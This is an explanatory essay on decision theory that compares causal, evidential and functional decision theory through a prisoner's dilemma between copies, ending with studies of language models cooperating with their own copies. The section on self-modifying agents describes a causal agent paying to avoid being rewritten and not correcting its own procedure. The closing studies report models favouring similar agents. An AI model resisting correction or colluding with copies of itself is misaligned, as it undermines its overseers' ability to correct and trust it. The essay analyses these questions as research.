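These theories give different answers in the tobacco companies' story, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. With the numbers used earlier, the expected value under EDT is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. In FDT's graph, no arrow runs from the output of your decision function to the gene, because the gene doesn't compute or predict what you will decide. The probability of cancer is therefore the same either way, and smoking is better by 1. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) places the theories on a scale according to how much of the world changes when an agent imagines acting differently. The most changes under EDT and the least under CDT, with FDT in between.

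Spohn also recommends smoking, because the gene is causally upstream of the decision. He adds a variant in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, he thinks you should get rid of the desire if you can, and not smoke. His verdict depends on whether the harm is downstream of the decision. Leslie wanted a similar limit when he said that you can ensure your twin's behavior but not your twin's genes.

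Yudkowsky and Soares accept EDT's defense that smokers have already noticed their desire to smoke, and they recommend that philosophers drop the smoking lesion example. They add that the example is unfair to EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

The same defense doesn't stop EDT from cooperating with a copy. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, explains that if you and another person deliberate in the same way, knowing your own desires and inclinations beforehand doesn't tell you how the deliberation will end. You find that out by deciding, so your decision is still evidence about the other person's.

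Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a case in which there is a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumor is true, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. You receive the letter. An evidential decision theorist pays because paying means that there are no termites, and noticing her own desires doesn't change this. Under FDT, you refuse, because your policy affects when you get such letters but not whether you have termites. Someone who pays loses an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

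FDT's distinction between a gene and a prediction is sometimes hard to apply. Suppose the organizer of the token trade has no copy of you and pays you $200 if you are a "type G" program, because type G programs have always given. If the organizer finds your type by working out what your code will do, the payment depends on F, and under FDT you should give. If the organizer only reads a label, the label works like a gene and you should keep your token. The record of who got paid could be the same in both cases. A defender can reply that the record would not last, since type G programs that followed FDT would start keeping their tokens. That is fair, but an agent then has to know how the organizer identifies its type, not just how reliable the organizer has been.

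### When do two programs compute the same function?

FDT also needs a test for whether another player runs your decision function. Comparing the code character by character, as CliqueBot does, is too strict.

Comparing outputs is too lenient a test of whether the other program's output would have been different if the agent's had been. A card with "7336" printed on it agrees with a calculator adding 6288 and 1048, but the number on the card doesn't depend on the sum. Similarly, a program that always gives will match an FDT agent that gives, but the agent should keep its token against that program and collect $300.

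Soares argues that whatever the test is, two players can pass it without sharing a whole mind. If you and he played a simple coordination game, such as High and Low, you would both do the same short calculation, which uses only a small part of your thinking, and pick High. If you each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and got a bonus for identical drawings, you would almost certainly miss the bonus, because the drawings depend on everything that makes you different. So a predictor may know that you will take one box without having any idea what you would draw.

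This makes FDT relevant to people as well as programs, if people really decide by such a simple procedure. Soares concedes that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem brings much more of their personality into the decision. Two such people may have far less in common than it seems from the game.

### Red walls and green walls

Different observations cause a problem even for players with identical code, because FDT's formula includes the agent's observations in the function's input. The player in the red room therefore intervenes on F(red), while the copy's move is F(green), a separate node. Unless the graph connects the two nodes, the red player again compares 200*p* with 100 + 200*p* and keeps the token.

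Topper avoids this by including in *x* only the facts that matter to the problem. The color of the walls doesn't affect the payoffs, so both players have the same input. Ignoring wall color seems sensible, but an agent has to work out which differences matter before it can tell whether it is facing a copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to each possible observation. The next table shows what you would win under each policy if your copy followed it too.

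| Policy | You are in the red room | You are in the green room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in both rooms | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Keep in both rooms | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Keep in red, give in green | $300 | $0 | $150 |
| Give in red, keep in green | $0 | $300 | $150 |

If you choose before you know your room, the best policy is to give in both. But if you have seen red walls and now care only about the player in the red room, "keep in red, give in green" looks best, because it gets that player $300. The player in the green room reasons the same way and prefers the opposite policy, so both keep their tokens and get $100 each. Choosing a policy helps only if you still weigh both rooms equally after you know which one you are in.

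The trouble is that each player wants money for *me*, and that word refers to a different person for each of them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists such "indexical" values among several problems this line of research has uncovered. It suggests that FDT's supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting their work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance.

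### The identifiability problem

Two simple games show another drawback of relying on sameness. In both, you and an exact copy each say "heads" or "tails". You each win a point for saying the same word in the matching game, and for saying different words in the mismatching game.

You are certain to win the matching game. In the mismatching game, the best you can do is toss a coin and win half the time, and if your copy's coin always lands the same way as yours, you are certain to lose. But swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the matching game into the mismatching game. Ordinary game theory treats two games that differ only in their labels as the same game. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* concludes that superrationality and related theories can't treat them as the same.

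The token trade has the same weakness. Suppose the organizer switches the wires in one room, so that the "give" button there keeps the token and the "keep" button gives it. Both players know this, but neither knows whose wires are switched. Exact copies press the same button, so however well they reason, one gives the token and the other keeps it. One player always gets $300 and the other gets nothing.

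One reader suggested letting the players see which of them is player 1, so that they could win the mismatching game by following the rule "player 1 says heads, player 2 says tails". The reply was that twins who can see their numbers also no longer have to make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anything that lets the players coordinate on different moves removes the guarantee that they will make the same move.

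None of this proves that cooperating with a copy is a mistake. The post defends the reasoning in both games and argues that we should expect less from a theory of rational choice. Exact copies physically respond to labels in the same way, and a theory that uses this fact can't also ignore labels.

### What if the function had returned something else?

To compare its options, an agent that follows FDT has to consider outputs that its function doesn't return. Topper supposes that *f* is the decision function, *x* is the problem, and *f*(*x*) is in fact *b*. To evaluate another act *c*, the agent has to ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c*. But it is mathematically impossible for *f*(*x*) to be *c*, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from such an impossibility a *counterpossible* or *logical counterfactual*.

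Schwarz makes this a central objection in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He finds FDT's advice in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His objections to the impossible supposition don't depend on his verdict in that case.

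Mathematicians suppose something false when they prove a statement by contradiction. They accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked like this, it would be true that if F had returned "keep", the copy would have kept its token. It would be equally true that the copy would have given it away, and so would any other claim about what would have happened. Spurious proofs misled the agent choosing between $5 and $10 for the same reason.

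Using probabilities doesn't obviously help. An agent that supposes F returned "keep" should presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic. But if basic arithmetic implies that F returns "give", the agent's probabilities are incoherent, because it is certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that basic arithmetic rules out. Schwarz notes that this threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to justify FDT with a theorem by James Joyce that requires coherent probabilities.

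He also asks whether F would have returned different answers in other problems if it had returned a different answer in the token trade. If so, an agent might keep its token because of what those different answers would bring it in the other problems.

In one of Schwarz's examples, your father plays the role of the copy. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A reader replied that if every generation is certain to decide alike, the story is contradictory, because nobody can explain how the family began. Schwarz answered that he meant a father who only probably decided as you do. That version is not contradictory, and he sees no sense in which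 followers of FDT do better in it.

### Replies and newer attempts

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say how to work out subjunctive dependence in general, so someone has to supply the graph that their formula requires. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow from a conjecture before anyone knows whether it is true, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its act would change.

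This reply works best for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. Supposing that an open conjecture is false is like supposing that it will rain tomorrow, but supposing it false is much harder to make sense of once we have a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent following FDT can be almost certain of its own output, so its situation may often be closer to the one where we have a proof. The diagonal rule avoids this problem by preventing the agent from proving its own choice in advance.

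Schwarz asks why the agent can't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who keeps its token here. This is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss and reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function. If you imagine that your own program were different, your copy still runs the original one. You would also have to suppose that the copy changed with you, and this second supposition is what needs explaining.

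FDT's proponents also accuse CDT of relying on impossibilities, since it has you imagine your act changing while your decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that when a causal decision theorist imagines acting differently, she imagines that her decision function returned something different. In the token trade, then, if she had given, she would no longer have been an exact copy of the other player. Lewis's small miracle describes such a case, which is logically possible. So the charge seems mistaken, and impossible suppositions are mainly a problem for FDT.

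Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. A *logical inductor* is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent that uses one never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. If it wrongly believes that giving leads to disaster, it keeps its token and never learns that it was wrong.

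*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents its agents as a way to keep the main insight of FDT without using logical counterfactuals, which it says still lack a mathematical definition. These agents predict the consequences of an act by conditioning on it, so they can take account of others who resemble them. But they follow a form of EDT, so whether they avoid the mistake about the gene depends on how well their predictions already account for what they know about themselves.

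In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines EDT and CDT precisely using structural equations, a standard tool for studying causes. Sjölander also proposes a *personal decision theory*, under which agents maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility, and proves it optimal under certain assumptions. Sjölander judges a theory by how well people would do if someone enforced it across a whole population, for example through education. If both players in the token trade belong to that population, enforcing a theory changes both of them at once. On the causal view, a single player who is deciding whether to give cannot change the other player this way.

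Schwarz suggests a simpler way to build agents that cooperate with their copies: keep CDT and change what the agents want. As in the game with gray rooms, a causal decision theorist who cares equally about both players' winnings gives her token. This requires neither logical counterfactuals nor a test for whether two programs compute the same function. But such an agent gives its token to anyone whose winnings it values equally, copy or not, while an agent that follows FDT can remain selfish and still give to its copy.

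## Does losing to a copy show that causal decision theory is wrong?

Two causal decision theorists who play the token trade as exact copies leave with $100 each, while two copies that treat each other as mirror images leave with $200 each. The larger payoff may not show that the second pair made the better decision.

Critics of CDT have long made this argument about Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and causal decision theorists with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis repeats their argument as a taunt: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

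### Riches for the irrational

Lewis answers that causal decision theorists never had a choice about the million. The predictor foresaw what they would do and left the closed box empty, so the most they could get was the thousand, and they got it. Following Gibbard and Harper, he concludes that if someone predicts behavior well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up rich. He prefers to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", because the choice doesn't cause the payment. James Joyce has defended CDT in the same way.

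The next table applies this reply to the token trade. It shows what each agent could have won, on the causal view, given what its copy did.

| | By giving | By keeping | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist, whose copy keeps | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Cooperator, whose copy gives | $200 | $300 | $200 |

The causal decision theorist won as much as possible in a bad situation, while the cooperator was in a good one and gave up $100. With the same partner, the causal decision theorist would always win $100 more than the cooperator.

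Schwarz also thinks we should compare only agents who face the same choice. He imagines a dinner for decision theorists where supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory.

The host of the dinner treats people differently because of their theories, but the organizer of the token trade offers everyone the same terms. The causal decision theorist is in a bad situation only because her copy reasons as she does, so it seems odd to call her result bad luck. She can still say that her choice doesn't affect the copy's reasoning, however closely it resembles her own.

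A follower of FDT would reject the table. On that theory, $0 and $300 were never possible, and both agents had the same choice between $200 and $100. So the two sides can't agree on a fair comparison until they agree on what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a similar dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica thinks that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if you repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way each time. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. When Erica presses her to say which comparison would be fair, Chloe resorts to familiar formulations of CDT.

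### Lewis's standoff

Lewis also asks whether followers of EDT have to accept his moral. He imagines the predictor announcing that he will now leave the million only for people he predicts will act irrationally by EDT's standards.

The story contradicts itself whichever option EDT condemns, and also if it condemns neither. If EDT condemns taking one box, the million goes to people who take one box, so EDT recommends taking one box. If it condemns taking both, the million goes to people who take both, so EDT recommends taking both. If it condemns neither, the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by $1,000, so EDT does condemn taking one box.

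The predictor fails because EDT recommends whatever an agent expects to make it rich. Its followers can therefore keep treating expected riches as a sign of rationality, and followers of CDT can keep denying that they are. Lewis regretfully calls this "a standoff". This seems right, so the taunt gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her mind unless she already accepts her opponents' standard.

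Followers of EDT don't always end up richer, either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case like the letter about termites. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a perfect predictor asks it for $100 million on the same terms as the letter (no scandal and it will pay, or a scandal and it won't). EDT again recommends paying, and CDT recommends refusing. The average losses, in millions of dollars, are:

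A program that pays: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

A program that refuses: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

But a follower of EDT can answer much as Lewis did. Among programs that have received the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. Which kind does better depends on whether we start counting losses before or after the message arrives.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another case, a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks EDT's higher average returns in Newcomb's problem show little, because for almost any two theories, some cases favor one and some favor the other.

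### Binmore's fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore thinks the usual argument for cooperating with a twin is a mistake, which he calls the "fallacy of the twins" in *Game Theory* (2007). According to the argument, two rational people facing the same problem will make the same choice, so Alice and Bob will either both cooperate or both defect. Alice prefers that both cooperate, so she should cooperate.

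Binmore objects that this assumes Bob will match Alice *whatever she does*. Bob is supposed to be rational, and one of the two choices is irrational, so he won't make that choice just because Alice does. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore recalls thinking something similar, "I am not everybody; I am just me," when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did.

This is a good objection to Hofstadter's superrationality, which relies only on both players being rational. If Alice reasons badly, a rational Bob needn't make the same mistake. An exact copy would, however, and Binmore treats that kind of case differently. He says the argument would be correct if Alice and Bob were genetically identical twins and we were asking which genetically determined behavior best promotes biological fitness. But he says this would be a one-player game, and so not a Prisoner's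 Dilemma. He says weaker links also rule out a Prisoner's Dilemma, because any correlation between the players' choices means that they aren't choosing independently.

So we can't cite Binmore's fallacy as proof that you should defect against a copy. If the token trade against a copy is a game for one player, that player gets $200 by giving and $100 by not giving, so she should give. But Binmore doesn't concede quite that much about the twins. A gene that shapes both twins' behavior is like code that a programmer writes for both copies. The behavior produced by the best gene for the pair may not be what one twin should do if she can choose for herself.

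Binmore's argument also depends on what "independently" means. Two copies choose independently in the causal sense but not in the probabilistic sense. If causal independence is enough for a Prisoner's Dilemma, the copies are playing one even though their choices are correlated.

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* examines this assumption. He calls a choice rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, a player who believes that the other will do whatever she does can rationally cooperate. To show that she is irrational, we need to add the rule that she must keep the same beliefs about the other player's move when she considers a different move of her own. Bonanno finds that game theorists have often made this rule part of their definition of rationality, sometimes without stating it.

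They don't impose such a rule on beliefs about other people. If two players went to the same business school, a third player may reasonably expect them to act alike, even if neither influences the other. Bonanno concludes that a player who expects her opponent to match her may hold a farfetched belief, but not necessarily an irrational one. If the opponent is an exact copy, the belief isn't farfetched. A causal decision theorist can hold this belief and still defect, because she is choosing one of the two moves, while the third player is only predicting them.

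### Acts, policies and programs

The argument from results tends to treat three questions as one, although they may have different answers. The first is whether to give your token now that you are in the room. The second is which policy you should bind yourself to before the game. The third is which decision procedure a programmer should build into a machine that someone will copy.

The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon that scans your brain and tortures you if you are more than minimally rational. You would then be better off irrational, so it would be sensible to take a pill that made you irrational. It doesn't follow that the foolish things you did afterward would be sensible too. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it can be rational to act on it, but Derek Parfit gave counterexamples.

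Binmore rejects a similar step from commitments to acts. He imagines that players can visibly commit themselves to one of two dispositions, JOHN or CLINT. JOHN always defects. CLINT cooperates with anyone who has also committed to CLINT and defects against everyone else. Both players should choose CLINT, and they will then cooperate. Binmore says this shows only that CLINT is the rational choice in a game about choosing dispositions, which is a different game from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can still choose freely.

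Soares and Fallenstein are mainly interested in the programmer's question. They claim that an agent that will play against a perfect copy of itself shouldn't follow CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept this as advice to someone who writes the agent's code before it is copied. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, CDT itself can recommend building an agent that doesn't follow CDT.

She disagrees with their next claim, that you would do better to cooperate if you ever *find yourself* facing such a copy. Soares and Fallenstein don't separate the two claims as sharply as she does, because they want a formal procedure for identifying the best available action, so that programmers could approximate that procedure in machines. They would count it as a defect if the procedure recommended one act to an agent and a different act to its designer. A causal decision theorist would reply that the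 agent and the designer have different options.

### Before and after the copying

The same difference can arise for one agent at different times. Soares and Fallenstein describe four events, which we can place on successive days. On Monday, a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite its own code. On Tuesday, someone copies it. On Wednesday, the original and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves. On Thursday, they play the token trade.

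On Monday, the agent can foresee that if it still follows CDT on Thursday, both players will keep their tokens and get $100 each. If it rewrites itself to give its token, Tuesday's copying will duplicate the change, and each will get $200. CDT recommends rewriting because, on Monday, the copy is like a mirror image: the rewriting causes both later moves.

If the agent misses this chance, then on Wednesday it can change only its own code. Becoming a program that gives would cost it $100 whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone. CDT makes the same recommendation even if the agent knows that the copy will rewrite itself if and only if the agent does.

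Monday's commitment has to be binding, because an agent that only planned to give would reconsider on Thursday and keep its token. Rewriting its program works because the agent then no longer follows CDT in this game and so has no reason to reconsider.

A CDT agent commits both players to giving only if it cares about both of them or can't make them act differently. It doesn't do this because it values cooperation itself. Suppose that on Monday it cares only about the player who will be in the red room, and its program can distinguish red walls from green ones. Its best commitment is then "keep in red, give in green", which wins that player $300.

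After the copying, a CDT agent may even pay to avoid the change it would have welcomed earlier. Suppose a technician visits each room on Wednesday and says he will rewrite the agent's program to give unless it pays him $99 from its winnings. Each agent thinks the rewriting would cost it $100, so each pays. Each then keeps its token, wins $100, and has $1 left after paying. If both had refused, each would have left with $200.

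### What would a CDT agent turn itself into?

Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent that can modify itself would fix only part of this problem. If it can rewrite itself at time *t*, it will turn itself into an agent that always does what would have been best according to causal reasoning at *t*. The new agent gives its token when playing copies made after *t*, because the rewriting also causes their moves, but keeps it when playing copies made before *t*, because the rewriting has no effect on them.

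Suppose someone copies the agent on Tuesday and again on Friday, and the agent rewrites itself on Wednesday. It will give its token to Friday's copy but not to Tuesday's. Tuesday's copy will have rewritten itself in the same way on Wednesday, so the two may still have the same code when they meet, but both will keep their tokens.

The rewritten agent therefore needs to know when its opponent was copied. If it can't find out, let *s* be the probability, as the agent sees it when rewriting itself, that the copying will come later. A policy of giving gains $100 against a later copy and loses $100 against an earlier one, so its expected advantage is:

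100*s* − 100(1 − *s*) = 200*s* − 100

The agent should adopt the policy if *s* is above one half.

Soares and Fallenstein use a story about blackmail to show why the cutoff could matter. A researcher has a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and a trading program at least $150 million. Once it is released, only a payment of $100 million from the program can stop it. The researcher can predict what the program will do from its code, and will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher expects a program that follows CDT to pay and releases the virus.

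If the program foresees the threat before the researcher gets its code, CDT recommends that it rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher will then read the new code and not release the virus. But the researcher may already have the original code when the program gets the chance to rewrite itself, and may use that code to predict whether it will. From the program's point of view, nothing it does now affects this prediction. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, committing to refuse would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

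They call this case *retro blackmail*. A version of CDT that chooses a policy in advance for every possible observation still fails here, because it treats the researcher's prediction from the old code as independent of its choice. They conclude that programmers can't rely on a CDT machine to correct its own decision procedure, since anyone who has kept the machine's original code can put it in a situation that began before the correction.

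### Should the date of copying matter?

Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent wants the same things on Monday and on Wednesday, yet CDT tells it to arrange to give on one day and to keep on the other. Philosophers call a theory that can recommend its own replacement in this way "not self-recommending". An agent that follows FDT does not need to bind itself on Monday, because it would give on Thursday anyway.

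A causal decision theorist can reply that timing matters whenever we care about causes. Locking the door keeps a burglar out if you do it before he arrives, but it is useless after he has taken the silver, even though you wanted to keep the silver the whole time. Similarly, a change to the code affects two moves if it is made on Monday but only one if it is made on Wednesday. Wanting to bind yourself also doesn't show that you would otherwise act irrationally, since the demon gives even a perfectly rational person a reason to take the pill.

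However, the demon could equally torture people for following FDT or EDT, so the pill is little evidence about which theory is right. In the token trade, nobody punishes anyone for following a theory, and CDT's followers need a commitment that FDT's followers don't. This is an advantage of FDT for anyone building a machine. Lewis would deny that it is any evidence about which act is rational on Thursday.

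The objection is harder to dismiss if nobody does any copying. Suppose two programmers who have never met happen to write the same program, and the two programs play the token trade. They match as reliably as any copies, but no single change to the code could ever have affected both. If the programs follow CDT, neither ever had a causal reason to commit itself to giving to the other, and each gets $100. If one programmer had written the program and let it rewrite itself before copying it, each copy would have got $200. It is hard to see why the origin of two identical programs should matter so much to what they ought to do now, unless one already accepts that only causes matter.

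A designer can avoid most of these problems because she writes the code before anyone copies it. Even if she follows CDT herself, she should build a machine that gives its token to every exact copy, whenever the copy is made. If she instead builds a CDT machine and lets it rewrite itself later, it will still refuse to give its token to copies made before the rewrite. But neither method gives her a causal reason to make the machine cooperate with an identical program that a stranger has already written.

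## How do artificial agents behave when they meet their own copies?

Unlike people, programs can meet exact copies of themselves. Software agents that buy, bid and trade increasingly run on *language models*, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and reason in ordinary language. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that agents on both sides of an interaction often already use the same family of models.

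Two runs of one model are usually not exact copies in the sense used so far. They have the same code and learned settings, and can receive the same instructions, but each run normally draws its own random numbers as it writes. If each run has a 70 percent chance of giving its token, the two make the same move only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

### Agents that predict themselves

Most theories of machine learning treat an agent as *decoupled* from its world. A decoupled agent has beliefs about an environment that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. The environment may contain other players but never the agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues contrast decoupled agents with *embedded* ones. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both the agent and its environment. It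 predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, so what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others.

Suppose an embedded agent plays the token trade repeatedly with one partner and considers two universes. In the first, the partner runs the agent's own program and always makes the same move as the agent. In the second, the partner tosses a fair coin each time. The agent starts out 10 percent confident in the first universe. A coin-tosser would match it half the time, so each match doubles the odds of the first universe. The agent is 47 percent confident after three matches in a row and 64 percent confident after four. Let *w* be its confidence, and suppose it cares only about the present round.

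Giving: 200*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 + 100*w*

Keeping: 100*w* + 200(1 − *w*) = 200 − 100*w*

Giving is better when *w* is above one half, so the agent gives its token after the fourth match.

A decoupled agent that sees the same rounds learns how often its partner gives, but keeping its own token is worth $100 more regardless. If the agent had also considered a hidden wire between the rooms, however, each match would have made the wire seem more likely. The agent might then give its token because it had mistaken a copy for a mirror image.

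In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues describe, two identical copies of an AI agent play each other. A decoupled agent treats its twin's move as independent of its own and defects. An embedded agent recognizes that its twin works the same way, expects it to make the same decision, and cooperates.

Agents may be similar because they share an origin, like two runs of one model, or because they separately reached the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent that favors simple explanations expects some similarity to other agents from the start, because a universe with two runs of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs.

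They also prove that embedded agents approach what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. The result requires the true universe to be among those the agent considers, which is hard to arrange when the universe contains other agents predicting this one.

Predicting itself isn't enough to make an agent cooperate, however. The embedded agent gives because it also follows EDT.

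### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models respond when told how similar another agent is to them. Their Prisoner's Dilemma used the payoffs of the token trade divided by 100, so we can call the two moves giving and keeping. The researchers gave each model the rules and told it to maximize its own points. They then told it that the other agent had the same information and that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model answered with a probability for each move. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

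When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, kept its token essentially every time. The next table shows what happened as the score rose from 0 to 100 percent.

| Model | Effect of a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | A sharp switch from always keeping to always giving |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | The same change, spread over several scores |
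| Qwen 3.5 27B | A change from always keeping to always giving |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None, since it always kept |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A rise to 70 percent giving at a score of 80, then a fall back to none |
| GPT-4o | A slow rise in giving, with both moves common at every score |

The first six models began to give every time at scores between 60 and 80 percent. With only ten answers, a rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. But a change from never giving to always giving in all six models is hard to explain by chance.

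### The models' reasons

Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Every model relied heavily on its own payoff, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. So the models that gave mostly did so to increase their own payoff. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of answers.

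GPT 5.4 mini used the dominance argument even when the similarity score was 100 percent. So did Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote that two players who think identically will both see that keeping dominates, and so will both keep. A causal decision theorist gives the same reply to Hofstadter. This argument may explain why Claude stopped giving when the similarity was greatest, though a model's written reasons don't always explain its answer. At 80 percent, Claude used the argument in one answer and calculated in another that giving was worth more.

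The prompt may also have influenced the results. The researchers told each model that the two agents were "independently trying to maximize" their own points, so that models wouldn't read the score as an instruction to coordinate. But a model could take "independently" to mean that its partner's move was unrelated to its own.

### From independent players to exact copies

Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* to describe the reasoning of many of the models. Suppose all players use the same strategy and one considers switching to another. Each of the others makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the old strategy. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would raise that player's expected payoff.

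When *b* is 0, nobody else switches, so the equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone switches together, so the players are in equilibrium only if they use the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it.

In the token trade, suppose both players keep, so that each gets $100. If you consider giving instead, the other player gives too with probability *b*:

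Switching to giving: 200*b* + 0 × (1 − *b*) = 200*b*

This is more than $100 when *b* is above 0.5. Now suppose both players give, and each gets $200. If you consider keeping instead:

Switching to keeping: 100*b* + 300(1 − *b*) = 300 − 200*b*

This is more than $200 when *b* is below 0.5. Keeping is therefore the only equilibrium below 0.5, and giving is the only one above it. At 0.5, both are equilibria.

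Lewis's threshold for the same game was 0.75. The figures differ because he measured how often a partner matches you, and a partner who fails to match you makes the opposite move. In a similarity equilibrium, a partner who doesn't follow your switch stays put. Compare the two at 70 percent, starting from mutual keeping:

| | You give | You keep |
|---|---|---|
| The partner matches you 70 percent of the time | $140 | $160 |
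| The partner follows a switch 70 percent of the time | $140 | $100 |

Giving is worth the same in both rows. Keeping is worth less in the second row because a partner who stays put is also keeping, so you have no chance of the $300.

Both thresholds follow from the earlier requirement that your giving must raise your partner's probability of giving by more than one half. That probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75 for a partner who matches you 75 percent of the time, and from 0 to *b* for one who follows your switch with probability *b*.

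The prompt never specified what a dissimilar partner would do, and the models made different assumptions. At a score of 40 percent, Qwen assumed that a partner who didn't copy it would keep, and correctly calculated a threshold of 50 percent. At 80 percent, Claude assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of whatever Claude did, and calculated the equivalent of $160 for giving and $140 for keeping. At 70 percent, the two methods would recommend different moves.

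Some of the models' behavior fits the theory well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, which is like making the other player's token worth $500 to you, the threshold for cooperating fell to 20 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly every time once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior. When Gemini had the most time to reason, it switched sharply to cooperation at about 50 percent, as the theory predicts.

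The theory also helps with High and Low, the game in which causal decision theorists could get stuck on the worse result. If both players pick Low and get 1, switching to High is worth 10*b*, so they switch if their similarity is above 10 percent. But some games have no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the idea mainly as a description of what language models do, and they accept that a causal decision theorist would reject it.

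### Scores that carry no information

An evidential decision theorist should care about a similarity score only if it is evidence of what her partner will do. To see whether the models made this distinction, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score came from. Seven sources were existing tests of such things as expert knowledge, moral judgment and personality. The researchers also designed a test of behavior in similar Prisoner's Dilemmas and two that compared random die rolls or coin tosses.

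Gemini and Claude responded to scores from random numbers much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated those scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100 percent. When the prompt instead gave the percentage by which the agents were "different", which conveyed the same information, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero. So we can't count every model that cooperated as a careful follower of EDT.

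The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and had those models play each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, the models often gave different answers, so their scores were low and they nearly always defected. Their average payoff was equivalent to $102 in the token trade. When each model instead read its partner's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, it gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to $162.

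The models did better because they estimated that they were more alike, even though they still disagreed as much on the exam. This improvement depends on both partners responding to the score. GPT 5.4 mini kept its token at every score, so if its partner gave a token in response to a high score, the partner would get nothing and GPT 5.4 mini would get $300.

### The same model or the same reasoning?

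A model that cooperates with its copy might be favoring its own kind, or it might expect the copy to reason as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) tried to separate these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. In that study, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their cooperation depended on the expected match in behavior.

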